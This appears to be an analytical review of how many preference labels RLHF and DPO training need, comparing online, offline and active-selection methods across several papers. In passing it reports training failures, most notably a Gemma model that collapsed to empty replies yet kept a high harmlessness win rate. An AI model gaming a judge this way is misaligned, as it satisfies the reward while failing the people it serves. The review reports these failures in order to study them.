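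An ensemble can distinguish two answers predicted to be equally good from two whose ranking is uncertain. The researchers attached 100 small networks to the reward model, all reading the same internal representation of the prompt and answer. These add less than 5% to the number of parameters. Each network has a fixed random part and a part that learns from the labels. On answers like those already labelled, the learned parts correct for the random ones and the networks' predictions agree. On unfamiliar answers, the random parts make the predictions differ. If all 100 networks predict 0.5, the variance is zero. If half predict 0.1 and half predict 0.9, the average is still 0.5 but the variance is 0.16. The 16 answers to a prompt form 120 possible pairs, and the judge sees the pair with the highest variance.

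One prompt asks whether a comment about getting water from vegetables is positive or negative in sentiment. The pair of answers with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which give a judge no reason to prefer either, while the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." Labelling fresh answers makes such uninformative pairs more common as training goes on, because two samples from a well-trained model are often nearly the same. Ziegler and colleagues had already noticed that similar answers from a single model made up much of their data and that labellers often disagreed about them.

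An earlier experiment suggests that choosing which pairs to label can save labels even when the language model is fixed. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) reached high performance with far fewer queries by using active exploration. Its best rule, double Thompson sampling, draws plausible reward functions at random from the uncertainty model and compares the answers those functions favour. The experiment trained only the reward model and kept the language model fixed, so new behaviour could not make the labels outdated. The choice of pairs may therefore explain some of the later tenfold saving, although other experiments on active selection suggest otherwise.

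### What the tenfold saving leaves out

The online methods also sample about eight times as many answers per label as the offline method. For each labelled prompt, they sample 16 answers to that prompt and 16 to an unlabelled one, while the offline method samples two answers for the judge and two more when it trains the language model. The saving in labels didn't require more sampling overall, however. By the point where the methods match, the information-directed one has sampled about 640,000 answers and the offline one about 800,000.

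The comparison lacks an obvious control, in which a developer collects 20,000 labels offline, trains a reward model on them, and uses it to score 16 answers per prompt on many unlabelled prompts. The earlier experiments with separate reward models suggest that this would close some of the gap. Without this control, the comparison can't show how much of the saving comes from the age of the labels and how much from making better use of them.

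The offline method's label count also omits the judgements used to choose its final weights, which favours that method. To avoid overoptimisation, the researchers saved the model's weights every 160 batches and kept the version with the highest win rate on 1,000 test prompts. A run with 200,000 labels has about 20 such versions, so choosing among them takes about 20,000 judgements. With human judges, these would cost as much as the whole information-directed run. The researchers also used the test prompts to choose settings for the other methods.

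A larger concern is that the same model supplied the labels and decided which model won, as in the counselling experiments. Asghari and colleagues chose a judge much larger than the trained model so that its choices would be hard to imitate, as human choices are. This makes the task more realistic, but it doesn't rule out that the models learned habits that only this judge rewards. Unlike the judge, human labellers also get tired and take time to reply.

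Outsiders can't easily check any of this. The prompts are internal to Google, and Asghari and colleagues state that they did not aim to give enough detail for others to reproduce the results.

### The projected thousandfold gain

The paper's most striking claim is that one million labels collected this way would match a billion offline. Nobody ran that experiment. Asghari and colleagues fitted each method's win rate w after n labels with

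$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

and extended the curves. The second term is the share of contests the trained model still loses. The constant a is the number of labels at which the formula gives an even contest, and b sets how fast the losses shrink after that. Setting the two win rates equal gives the number of offline labels that n online labels are worth:

$$n_{\text{off}} = a_{\text{off}}\left(\frac{n_{\text{on}}}{a_{\text{on}}}\right)^{b_{\text{on}}/b_{\text{off}}}$$

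This is a power law, so any two points on it determine all the others. The paper states two: 20,000 online labels for 200,000 offline, and one million for one billion. Between them the online number grows 50-fold and the offline number 5,000-fold, so the exponent is log 5,000 / log 50, or about 2.2. The other rows in this table are arithmetic from those two points and do not appear in the paper:

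| Online labels | Offline equivalent | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 (stated) | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 6,600,000 | 66 |
| 20,000 (stated) | 200,000 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 44,000 | 4.4 |
| 5,000 | 9,800 | 2.0 |
| 2,800 | 2,800 | 1 |

On the line that shows a thousandfold gain at a million labels, the advantage disappears just below 3,000 labels. The bottom of the table is therefore far more relevant than the top to a developer with few labels.

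The exact crossing point is unreliable. The paper says only "fewer than" 20,000 labels, and if the true figure were 15,000, the crossing would move down to about 1,200. The published curves provide no real check on what happens near 3,000 choices, because the first labelled mark on the horizontal axis is at 10,000. The formula must also fail when there are few enough labels. Below *a* labels it gives a win rate under 50%, and eventually a negative one, whereas a model with no preference training would tie with itself, which is a win rate of 50%.

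A better reason to expect the advantage to shrink is that the online and offline methods both begin by labelling answers from the same starting model. The online method's answers become fresher only as training changes what the model writes, so the part of the saving that comes from fresh answers must fade as the budget gets smaller, wherever the exact crossing lies. Choosing informative pairs could still help from the beginning, since the ensemble picked out the "positive" and "Neutral" pair before it was trained on any labels.

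At the other end, the projection goes far beyond the data. A million labels is five times the number of training prompts, and a billion is 5,000 times. The formula also assumes that both methods would eventually win every contest. If offline RLHF levels off earlier, as it might with a fixed dataset of limited coverage, no number of offline labels would match the online method, and the gain would have no meaningful size. If the online method levels off first, the gain could be much smaller than 1,000.

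A thousandfold figure, even if correct, would make the difference in quality sound larger than it is. If each tenfold increase in offline labels added three points of win rate, closing a nine-point gap would take a thousand times as many offline labels.

### A related test with an outside judge

No one seems to have independently replicated the DeepMind result. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) cites it and tests a related method, but does not repeat its experiments. In the *AERO* method, the current model writes 20 answers to a prompt and each member of an ensemble of reward models votes for the best one. If the votes are split, a judge labels a pair. If the members mostly agree, their average prediction supplies a pseudo-label. The pseudo-labels are used to train the language model but never the reward models, so the ensemble isn't trained on its own mistakes.

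Their simplest comparison is online DPO, in which the current model writes two answers, the judge picks one and the model trains on the result with no reward model. The judge was again simulated, this time without noise. But Singhal and colleagues also tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, whose judge had no part in the training, which avoids one of the main weaknesses of the DeepMind experiment. The table shows length-corrected win rates for Llama 3 8B, which started at 29.7%:

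| Method | Labels | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 12,800 | 37.0% |
| Online DPO | 38,400 | 40.5% |
| AERO | 6,600 | 40.6% |
| AERO | 18,300 | 44.4% |

AERO matched online DPO with about a sixth as many labels. This agrees with the DeepMind finding that online collection works much better with a reward model, and it suggests that the benefit isn't limited to one judge's preferences. Each of these figures comes from a single run, though, and SEA, an earlier method that also used an ensemble, reached 44.4% with 27,300 labels.

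AERO's lead was clearest on Qwen2.5 1.5B, where it finished at 15.3% after 31,500 labels. SEA finished at 14.2% after 45,300 labels, and online DPO at 12.9% after 64,000. On Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, AERO finished at 11.7% after 27,300 labels, but SEA's 11.5% was too close for Singhal and colleagues to claim a winner. Online DPO on the same model rose from 8.1% at the start to 10.2% after 38,400 labels, then fell to 8.8% after 64,000. This was only one run, but the drop resembles the collapse that the affirmative nudge was meant to prevent.

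Every method in this experiment uses labels on the current model's answers, so the experiment doesn't test whether fresh labels work better than old ones. Its smallest reported budget is 5,700 labels, so budgets below 3,000 are untested here too.

### What a fixed dataset rules out

The theoretical case for online collection doesn't depend on any of these curves. A fixed dataset may contain no judgement on an answer that the starting model rarely gives. Suppose that an unusually good kind of reply to the panicking speaker appears once in 10,000 samples. A set of 3,000 comparisons contains 6,000 answers, so there is a 55% chance that it has no example of that reply. Now suppose that the developer trains on the first 2,000 comparisons, and that this makes replies with some of the same qualities more common, so that the good kind appears once in 100 samples. The remaining 1,000 comparisons,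 collected from the updated model, will then contain about 20 examples, with the total number of labels unchanged.

This works only if the first round moves the model in the right direction. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show how a reasonable-looking method can get stuck. They study optimistic methods, which favour answers that might be very good. One such method, VPO, scores an answer by the largest lead it might plausibly have over a fixed benchmark policy.

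In Li and Yan's example, answer A is worth 1, B and C are worth 0, and the benchmark policy mostly gives A. The model starts by giving all three equally often, so there is a 4 in 9 chance that its first pair doesn't include A. That pair's label then carries no information about how B or C compares with A. The method optimistically favours B and C because they could be much better than A, and it almost stops giving A. From then on it keeps comparing B with C, which can never correct the mistake. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, their theorem gives at least a 16% chance that the policy stays far from the best one for about 11,000 labels.

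Comparing each new answer with one from the reference policy fails when the reference policy is poor, because the new answer wins nearly every time and the labels don't show which of several good answers is best. Li and Yan instead compare an answer from the current policy with one from the policy just before it. The answers used for comparison then improve along with the model, and the labels reflect the differences that the latest update made.

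They measure success by regret, the total over all T rounds of how far each round's policy falls short of the best one. With one label per round, their bound on regret grows as

$$T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$$

With β = 0.1, the average shortfall per label then falls roughly as 1/T^0.48, so halving it takes about 4.3 times as many labels. The guarantee covers a single prompt with a fixed list of answers and gets worse as the list grows, so a developer can't use it to work out how many labels to buy for a language model. It is more useful as a warning that the current model's answers aren't automatically informative. DeepMind's rule also draws both answers from the current model, so it can't select an answer that is missing from its 16 samples.

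Online collection also has diminishing returns. *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2026) analyses a reward that is a weighted sum of d features, with one new comparison per round. For the hardest such rewards, every method has a regret, or total shortfall, of at least about d√K after K comparisons, and Jia's own method comes close to that limit. The average shortfall therefore shrinks no faster than 1/√K in the worst case, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many labels. Fresh labels may reduce the number needed by a large factor, but the last improvements will still require many labels.

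### Collecting in batches

A simulated judge can answer immediately at any hour, but human labellers can't. The delay affects online methods most, because training can't continue until each batch is labelled. With batches of 64, 20,000 labels take 313 rounds, which would mean 13 days of continuous work if labellers needed an hour per batch. Even 3,000 labels would take 47 rounds.

Ziegler and colleagues had trouble collecting labels from people online, while the model was training. A bug in the labelling, the reward model or the reinforcement learning could stop the entire run, and by the time they identified a careless labeller, the reward model had already been trained on some of that person's choices. They also failed to notice that labellers were rewarding copied sentences, which they blame on the difficulty of checking labels online. A developer who collected the labels offline could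 have found the problem before training began.

They recommend collecting labels in batches instead. The developer labels answers from the starting model, trains on them, then repeats the process with answers from the newly trained model. They cite a 2016 dialogue experiment by Jiwei Li and colleagues in which simulated feedback worked about as well in batches as online. In the iterated RLHF experiments described earlier, most of the reduction in overoptimisation came in about the first three rounds, so a developer with 3,000 labels might get much of the benefit from a few batches of 600 to 1,000 labels each.

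The DeepMind experiment can't confirm this. Its periodic method is a form of batching, but the first new model arrives only after 25,600 labels, and until then the method collects the same kind of data as the offline method. None of these experiments tested several small batches within a budget of a few thousand labels.

One of Ziegler and colleagues' practices would suit such a developer whether or not the larger savings hold up, because it uses the same labels for monitoring and training. At regular intervals, they showed labellers two answers from the current model alongside two from the starting model. They used the labellers' choices to measure how often the current model won, which a developer needs to know to decide when to stop. Because they used these choices only to evaluate the current model, they could then add them to the reward model's training data.

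## Whether choosing the pairs beats labelling at random

DeepMind's tenfold saving came partly from labelling fresh answers and partly from choosing which of them to compare. Active selection means labelling the pairs expected to be most informative. It appeals when labels are scarce, because a random pair may consist of two nearly identical answers.

Studies of active selection disagree about whether it helps. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) found that active selection, with as little as a sixth of the labelled data, did as well as or better than fixed ways of choosing pairs. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared an active rule with random choice across 27 combinations of task, judge and model, and random choice had the higher average win rate in 17.

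### Rules for choosing a pair

The simplest rule labels the pair whose winner is hardest to predict. Another, the one in DeepMind's method, labels the pair on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most. A third calculates how much information the label should give about which of the reward models is right:

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(p_i), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

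Here pᵢ is the probability that model i gives the first answer of winning, p̄ is the average over the n models, and H is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the result is. Suppose that a developer can afford to label one of these four pairs:

| Pair | Half the models predict | The other half predict | Average | Variance | Expected information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
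| B | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.063 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.048 | 0.24 |
| D | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

The first rule chooses A, although every model predicts a tie there and the label would be mostly chance. The ensemble rule chooses B. C has the highest expected information, because a surprising label there would reveal more. If the first answer lost, the developer could nearly rule out the half of the models that gave this result a 1% chance.

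A rule that looks for the largest predicted gap in quality chooses pair D. Its label would add almost no information to the reward models, but the clear contrast between a good and a bad answer may still be useful for training the language model. Melikidze and colleagues designed two such rules. One adapts double Thompson sampling, pairing the best answer under one sampled reward function with the worst answer under another.

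In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue against simply labelling the pair whose estimated reward difference has the widest confidence interval. Suppose the difference is estimated at 3 ± 2 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.5 for another. The first interval is four times as wide, but it runs from 1 to 5, so the winner is already clear. The second runs from −0.3 to 0.7, so more labels could still change the predicted winner. Their method therefore measures each pair's uncertainty relative to its distance from a tie. They report that it needs fewer labels than existing methods in tests of reward-model accuracy and best-of-N sampling.

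But near ties take the most labels to settle and matter least. If the true difference in reward is 0.2, the better answer wins 55% of the time, and it would take nearly 400 labels on that pair alone to be fairly sure which answer is better, though labels on similar pairs also help. A language model that gives the worse answer loses very little. Zhao and Jun want a reward model that puts every pair in the right order, which is a demanding goal with 600 labels.

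### Tournament pairing

A Swiss tournament, a format used in chess, matches entrants with similar scores in each round. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, adapted it as Swiss InfoGain. The first round pairs answers at random. In later rounds, the method uses the results so far to predict each possible match and favours pairs with a high value of p(1−p), where p is the predicted chance that the first answer wins. This value is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when one answer has a 90% chance of winning. Despite the method's name, this value measures only how hard the label is to predict. In the example above, the method would choose A.

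They tested Swiss InfoGain on 100 simulated items with hidden scores and measured how closely each method's estimates correlated with those scores. Swiss InfoGain used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairing with a Bradley-Terry model needed more than 17,500 to do better. They base their figure of 86% greater data efficiency on this difference.

That saving is unlikely to carry over to ordinary preference data. With 2,500 comparisons among 100 items, each item appears in about 50 comparisons, whereas an answer in a preference dataset often appears in only one. A tournament must also compare answers to the same prompt. Four rounds among 16 answers take 32 comparisons, so 2,500 labels would cover only 78 prompts, and the earlier evidence suggests that adding prompts usually helps more than adding pairs per prompt. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos did not train a language model,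 and their items had no text from which a reward model could generalise. The method makes more sense for ranking a fixed set of answers, such as the candidates for a small collection of model replies.

### Active selection in online DPO

Oh and colleagues tested active selection with candidate answers written by the model being trained, the setting where it should be most useful to current practice. Their tasks were harmless dialogue, helpful dialogue and following general instructions. They trained four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters to imitate preferred answers, then applied online DPO. The batch size, number of updates and reuse of each sample imply about 10,000 labels per run.

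Their active rule has two steps. It picks the prompts on which the model's own answers have the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small and fairly weak reward model, to GPT-5. In between were Skywork, a stronger reward model, and Beaver, which specialises in safety. These are some of the win rates against the starting model, averaged over three runs:

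| Task | Model | Judge | Random choice | Active selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Qwen3 1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | Gemma 2B | Beaver | 54.9% | 75.9% |
| Helpfulness | Qwen3 1.7B | Skywork | 62.3% | 64.3% |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |

Oh and colleagues describe the gains from active selection over random labelling as negligible, but there was no gain in the two GPT-5 rows. In the last row, the actively trained model did no better than the model it started from.

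A high win rate didn't always mean a better model. With DeBERTa judging harmlessness, random choice gave Qwen3 a win rate of 97.9% but lowered its average score on seven general benchmarks by 5.3 points. Active selection gave 96.7% and a fall of 2.1 points. In a Gemma run with Beaver as the judge, replies averaged 206 characters at first, but after 500 updates all 16 sampled replies were empty. Empty replies are harmless, and the win rate was still above 70%. With GPT-5-mini as the judge on the same task, benchmark scores rose slightly under both methods, so the damage depended heavily on the judge.

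Active selection seemed to protect Gemma from this kind of collapse. With DeBERTa as the judge of harmlessness, Gemma's benchmark score fell by an average of 0.4 points under active selection and 12.4 under random choice. But on general instructions with the same judge, Llama 3.2 3B lost 9.4 points under active selection and gained 1.1 under random choice. One bad run out of three can produce either result, so this is weak evidence that active selection makes training more stable.

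The active rule also took about 181 seconds per round of labelling and training, compared with 9 for random choice. Oh and colleagues count this twentyfold overhead against it. I would give the overhead less weight when humans provide the labels, because the extra three minutes cost about 20 cents on a processor rented at $4 an hour, which is less than the price of one human comparison.

The rule itself may explain much of the failure. A large implicit-reward gap means the model already predicts a clear winner. If the gap is 2, the model gives its favoured answer an 88% chance of winning. When the label agrees, DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.12 in the update, compared with 0.5 for a predicted tie. Entropy measures how varied the model's answers might be, not uncertainty about which answer people prefer. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active rule, so their result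 is weaker evidence against methods that use an ensemble.

### Choosing after the labels are in

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, use the opposite rule and report clear gains. They took four labelled datasets with between 61,000 and 385,000 comparisons. A model that had already been through preference training supplied the implicit rewards, and they kept the 10% of pairs in which the preferred answer's reward exceeded the rejected one's by the least. They then trained a different model with DPO. These are its length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

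| Dataset | Smallest gaps (10%) | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

The selected tenth matched or beat the whole dataset every time, to within a few hundredths of a point. But a random tenth averaged 18.1%, compared with 18.3% for the whole datasets, so most of the apparent reduction in data was possible without selection. Choosing the pairs added about one point.

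The results were more mixed for reward models. Training on the selected tenth of the pairs beat training on a random tenth on all four datasets, but beat training on the full set on only one. On Skywork, accuracy on reasoning questions dropped from 83.5% with all the data to 61.4% with the selected pairs.

This method shortens training but doesn't reduce the amount of annotation needed. Qi and colleagues rank the gaps by their signed value, so the first pairs they keep are those in which the selecting model scores the rejected answer higher. Identifying those pairs requires knowing which answer the judge rejected, so the developer has to have every pair labelled before discarding 90% of them. On Skywork, the run took 83 minutes instead of 126, including the time spent on selection.

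Keeping a tenth of a small dataset also leaves few pairs, such as 300 from 3,000 comparisons. On SHP, a tenth is still 38,500 pairs, and halving that to 5% of the data cut reward-model accuracy from 70.6% to 62.8%. Pairs where a good model's prediction differs from the label probably also include many labelling mistakes, so in a small, noisy dataset the rule could keep the errors and discard the correct labels. It may be more useful there for finding labels to check.

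### The quality of the preferred answer

The quality of the preferred answer may matter more than the size of the gap between the two answers, although one active rule looks for large gaps and another for small ones. Pan and colleagues gave each prompt five answers of differing quality, as graded by a large reward model, and built DPO datasets from different pairs of them. On UltraFeedback, when they kept the worst answer as the rejected one and improved the preferred answer from low quality to the best available, the length-corrected win rate rose from 25.8% to 36.5%. When they kept the best answer as the preferred one and varied the rejected answer, the rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%.

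They also separated the effect of the preferred answers' quality from the effect of the gap between preferred and rejected answers. Using better preferred answers with about the same gap added 7.1 to 8.7 points, while widening the gap with identical preferred answers added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

Their theory offers a reason. If preferred and rejected answers come independently from distributions π_w and π_l, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

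$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

When β = 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference policy, π_l and π_ref cancel. The trained model then reproduces the distribution of preferred answers, so it matches their quality. The quality of the rejected answers has little effect if those answers differ only where preferred answers are rare.

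This suggests that the sixfold saving may instead have come from better preferred answers, and that the labels may have been no more informative than labels on randomly chosen pairs. Melikidze and colleagues drew their candidates from 30 models, and their best rules deliberately include an answer with a high predicted reward. Those rules also beat InfoMax, which selects only for uncertainty. In the experiments by Oh and colleagues, one small model wrote all the candidates, so even the best of them was probably not much better than average.

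### Why the studies disagree

Few of these experiments used a small budget. The exception is Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*, who bought between 400 and 4,800 GPT ratings of a Llama 2 model's answers. Their active rule chose a varied set, so that no unlabelled example was too far from a labelled one. The studies differ in several ways at once:

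| | Melikidze and colleagues | Oh and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for selection | Ensemble of reward models | The trained model's entropy and implicit reward | Variety of the examples |
| Candidate answers | 30 different models | The current model | The starting model, four per prompt |
| Labels | One comparison per prompt | About 10,000 comparisons | 400 to 4,800 ratings |
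| Judge | A large language model | Reward models and GPT-5 | GPT |
| Active selection against random choice | Large saving | Mostly no gain | Small, mixed gain |

In Chen and colleagues' experiments with 1,200 ratings, random choice raised the model's AlpacaEval 2 score by 1.4 points, and the two versions of the active rule raised it by 1.0 and 0.9. With 1,700 ratings, the gains were 1.2 for random choice and 1.2 and 1.3 for the active versions. Results typically varied by about half a point between runs, so the differences between the methods are too small to mean much. The active versions did somewhat better than random choice on a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

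How the ratings were used mattered more than how the pairs were chosen. Training a separate evaluator on 1,700 ratings and having it label 15,000 pairs improved the model by over a point, while using the same ratings directly improved it by less than 0.1 points.

A separate uncertainty model could plausibly explain the conflict, since DeepMind's information-directed method also had one. But an ensemble needs labels before its disagreements reflect more than random starting weights. A small label budget probably also makes active selection less useful. Almost any new comparison is informative to a model trained on only 300, while after 100,000 a random pair is much more likely to repeat something the model has already learned.

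The quality of the judge can't fully explain why random choice won, because it also won with GPT-5 as the judge. Human judges could still change the result, but none of the three studies in the table had people label the pairs. People disagree most about answers that are nearly equal, so a rule that picks such pairs would collect the noisiest labels.

An experiment to settle this would give every run, including those that choose pairs at random, the same starting model and the same ensemble for training. Otherwise the benefit of having a reward model could not be separated from the benefit of selection. Each prompt would have two pools of 16 answers, one from the current model and one from models of very different sizes. The experiment would compare four rules for choosing pairs: random choice, ensemble disagreement, the largest predicted gap in reward, and a control that pairs the answer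 with the highest predicted reward with a random one. It would test each rule on both pools at 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 labels, with several repetitions, and a separate judge would evaluate the finished models. Having people label the pairs at every size would be expensive, but at 1,000 labels the eight combinations of rule and pool would need only 8,000 human comparisons per repetition.

If ensemble disagreement beat random choice in both pools, the labels it selects would be more informative. If the control did as well as the largest-gap rule, and both helped only in the mixed pool, both would need fewer labels because their preferred answers were better, and a developer could get the same benefit by improving the candidate answers. If no rule beat random choice with fewer than 10,000 labels, a developer with 1,000 could skip the selection step.

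## Side-by-side tests at shrinking dataset sizes

Few experiments vary the label budget and compare training methods at the same time. No published experiment seems to cut the labelled data for RLHF, self-judging and online DPO together. In the closest experiments, DeepMind compared four ways of collecting labels, none of them self-judging, and Kim and colleagues shrank the seed set for self-judging and DPO but trained no separate reward model. Comparing results across papers doesn't fill the gap, because the models, prompts and judges also differ.

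### Offline and online DPO from the same model

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024) come closest to a controlled comparison of old and fresh pairs in *LIONs*. They applied DPO to a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, already tuned to follow instructions, using random samples from a pool of 264,000 labelled pairs. The model trained on 10,000 of these pairs then generated five answers to each of up to 10,000 further prompts. They used Pair-RM, a public reward model, to select the best and worst answers to each prompt, then ran another round of DPO on the new pairs.

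The table gives each model's win rate against GPT-3.5 on 500 difficult user questions, with GPT-4o as the judge, and its average score on benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning.

| Training | Chat win rate | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 8.8% | 54.67 |
| 10,000 offline pairs | 12.7% | 55.31 |
| 100,000 offline pairs | 14.9% | 55.96 |
| 10,000 offline, then 1,000 online | 12.7% | 55.32 |
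| 10,000 offline, then 5,000 online | 13.4% | 55.31 |
| 10,000 offline, then 10,000 online | 14.6% | 55.32 |

Cutting the offline pairs from 100,000 to 10,000 removes 36% of the gain in chat and half of the gain on the benchmarks. Adding 10,000 online pairs recovers nearly all of the loss in chat, so 20,000 pairs in total do about as well there as 100,000 offline pairs. The online pairs do not improve the benchmark scores. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because the model wrote both answers in every online pair and is unlikely to learn new facts from its own writing.

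The row with 1,000 online pairs is the most relevant to a developer with few labels, and it shows no improvement. That may be due to chance, because a win rate of about 14% on 500 questions has a standard error of roughly 1.6 points. Even the rise from 12.7% to 14.6% could be due to chance.

The prompts may also explain part of the online gain. All the online prompts came from UltraFeedback, whose general instructions resemble the test questions. In the offline pool, UltraFeedback supplied only 23% of the pairs, while 28% were summaries of forum posts. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) compared four preference datasets and found that a larger dataset was no better than a smaller one that suited the task more closely. A fairer control would have used 10,000 more offline pairs from UltraFeedback alone.

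Yu and colleagues also tried to improve training on 10,000 offline pairs by selecting them for length, quality or variety. Training on 100,000 random pairs beat every selection rule, and only one rule did at least as well as 10,000 random pairs on both tests.

### A quarter of the data for factual accuracy

Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, reduced the amount of data for one method on one model. They start from the problem that labellers sometimes reward confidence over truth. For example, when comparing answers to a question about the capital of Australia, a labeller may prefer a fluent answer that names Sydney to one that says only "Canberra".

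Their method, F-DPO, gives each answer a second label h, which is 0 if the answer is factual and 1 if it contains false claims. If the preferred answer is false and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO swaps them. It then minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m-\lambda\,\Delta h)\big), \qquad \Delta h = h_l - h_w$$

Here m is the difference between the two log-probability ratios in the ordinary DPO loss, and Δh is 1 when only the rejected answer is false. In that case the loss subtracts λ from m, the factual answer's lead, so training keeps widening that lead for longer. When both answers are factual or both are false, Δh is 0 and the loss is the same as DPO's.

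With λ = 100, they trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on about 45,000 pairs, and then on a half and a quarter of them:

| Training data | Factuality score (out of 10) | Answers with clear errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.80 | 7.2% |
| 25% | 8.40 | 5.0% |
| 50% | 8.73 | 1.2% |
| 100% | 8.86 | 1.2% |

The model scored 7.80 before this training, 8.86 after training on the full dataset, and 8.40 after training on a quarter of it. Cutting the data to a quarter therefore removes 43% of the gain in score, and it also removes 63% of the reduction in answers with clear errors. Chaduvula and colleagues describe the fall from 8.86 to 8.40 as a loss of only about 5%, which measures the score from zero instead of from 7.80. Halving the data removes only 12% of the gain in score and none of the reduction in errors.

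Even the smallest set here has about 11,000 pairs, and the experiment did not test ordinary DPO at the smaller sizes. On the full data, ordinary DPO scored 7.90, or 8.33 when the researchers first swapped the two answers in pairs whose preferred answer was false. F-DPO did slightly better than either with a quarter of the pairs. For this task, knowing which answers were true apparently helped more than having four times as many pairs.

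Each pair had two factuality labels from GPT-4o-mini in addition to its preference label, so the quarter-sized set has about 34,000 labels, compared with 45,000 for ordinary DPO on the full dataset. GPT-4o-mini also scored the finished models. On a sample of answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.8 with human scores.

### Control tasks with a few hundred comparisons

Research on simulated robots uses far fewer labels. A labeller watches two short clips of movement and says which is better, and the learner also has a large collection of unlabelled recordings of movement. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used 100 to 500 human comparisons per task. The usual approach is to fit a reward for every time step and then run reinforcement learning on the recorded data.

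An and colleagues train a policy from preferences without learning a reward. They first train a network to predict which of two clips a person would prefer, and use it to label pairs of unlabelled clips. The policy then learns to choose actions closer to those in the preferred clip than to those in the rejected one. They varied the number of comparisons on two tasks with a simulated one-legged hopping robot, and their method beat the reward-based one at every dataset size. In one case with 200 comparisons, the robot trained with the reward-based method learned to stand still.

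This seems to contradict the theory that a separate reward model makes better use of few labels. But unlike DPO, the method trains a separate judge on the human comparisons and uses it to label new material. In that respect it is closer to semi-supervised reward modelling. It avoids dividing one verdict on a clip among the clip's 100 time steps. A reward model for language usually gives one score to a finished answer, so it doesn't have this problem.

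The baseline's scores also varied widely between runs. In the main experiments, where a score of 100 matches an expert, it averaged 59.7 and 67.8 on the two hopping tasks over five runs, with standard deviations of 26 and 32. The direct method averaged 73.2 and 107.2, with standard deviations of about 5. Unstable reinforcement learning on top of the reward probably explains some of the difference.

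An and colleagues also tried the method on a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, using 161,000 comparisons. People preferred the tuned model's answers to the original model's 69.7% of the time, compared with 66.7% for PPO with the same preference predictor. Each method had 300 trials, so the difference is nine answers.

Binary reward labelling goes further by training no reward model. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024, not the CoAct group) give every step of a preferred clip a reward of +1 and every step of a rejected clip −1 in *Binary Reward Labeling*, then train on these rewards with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. If no step occurs twice and rewards must lie between −1 and 1, no other choice of rewards fits the comparisons better, because the loss always falls as the preferred clip's total reward rises and the rejected clip's falls.

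With simulated labels, performance fell more slowly under binary labelling than under a reward model as the dataset shrank. A third method, IPL, barely changed with the number of labels and lost the smallest share of its performance, but its scores were the lowest on full-sized datasets. Across nine of these, they add up to 351, compared with 506 for the reward model and 587 for binary labelling.

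Xu and colleagues used the reward model only to relabel clips that the comparisons already covered, so it had little chance to be useful. In the language experiments by Swamy and colleagues, the benefit came from scoring answers that nobody had labelled. Xu and colleagues' result supports the argument that a reward model loses information from the comparisons. It provides little evidence about whether scoring many new answers, the main reason to train a reward model for language, makes up for that loss.

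*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) reports that more comparisons help on simulated robot-arm tasks when the robot can collect new experience during training. The experiment varied the number of comparisons only for the paper's own method, so it doesn't show whether other methods would lose more or less performance with fewer comparisons.

### Counting borrowed labels

In the LIONs experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo labelled about a third of the offline pool, and people labelled the rest. Pair-RM, itself trained on preference data, labelled every online pair. The figure of 10,000 online pairs excludes the comparisons used to train Pair-RM.

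Counting pairs also leaves out most of the judgements. Finding both the best and the worst of five answers by pairwise comparison takes at least six judgements, so 10,000 online pairs require at least 60,000. This hardly matters when a small reward model makes the judgements. If doctors had to make them, the online pairs could cost more than half as much as the 100,000 offline labels whose results they roughly matched.

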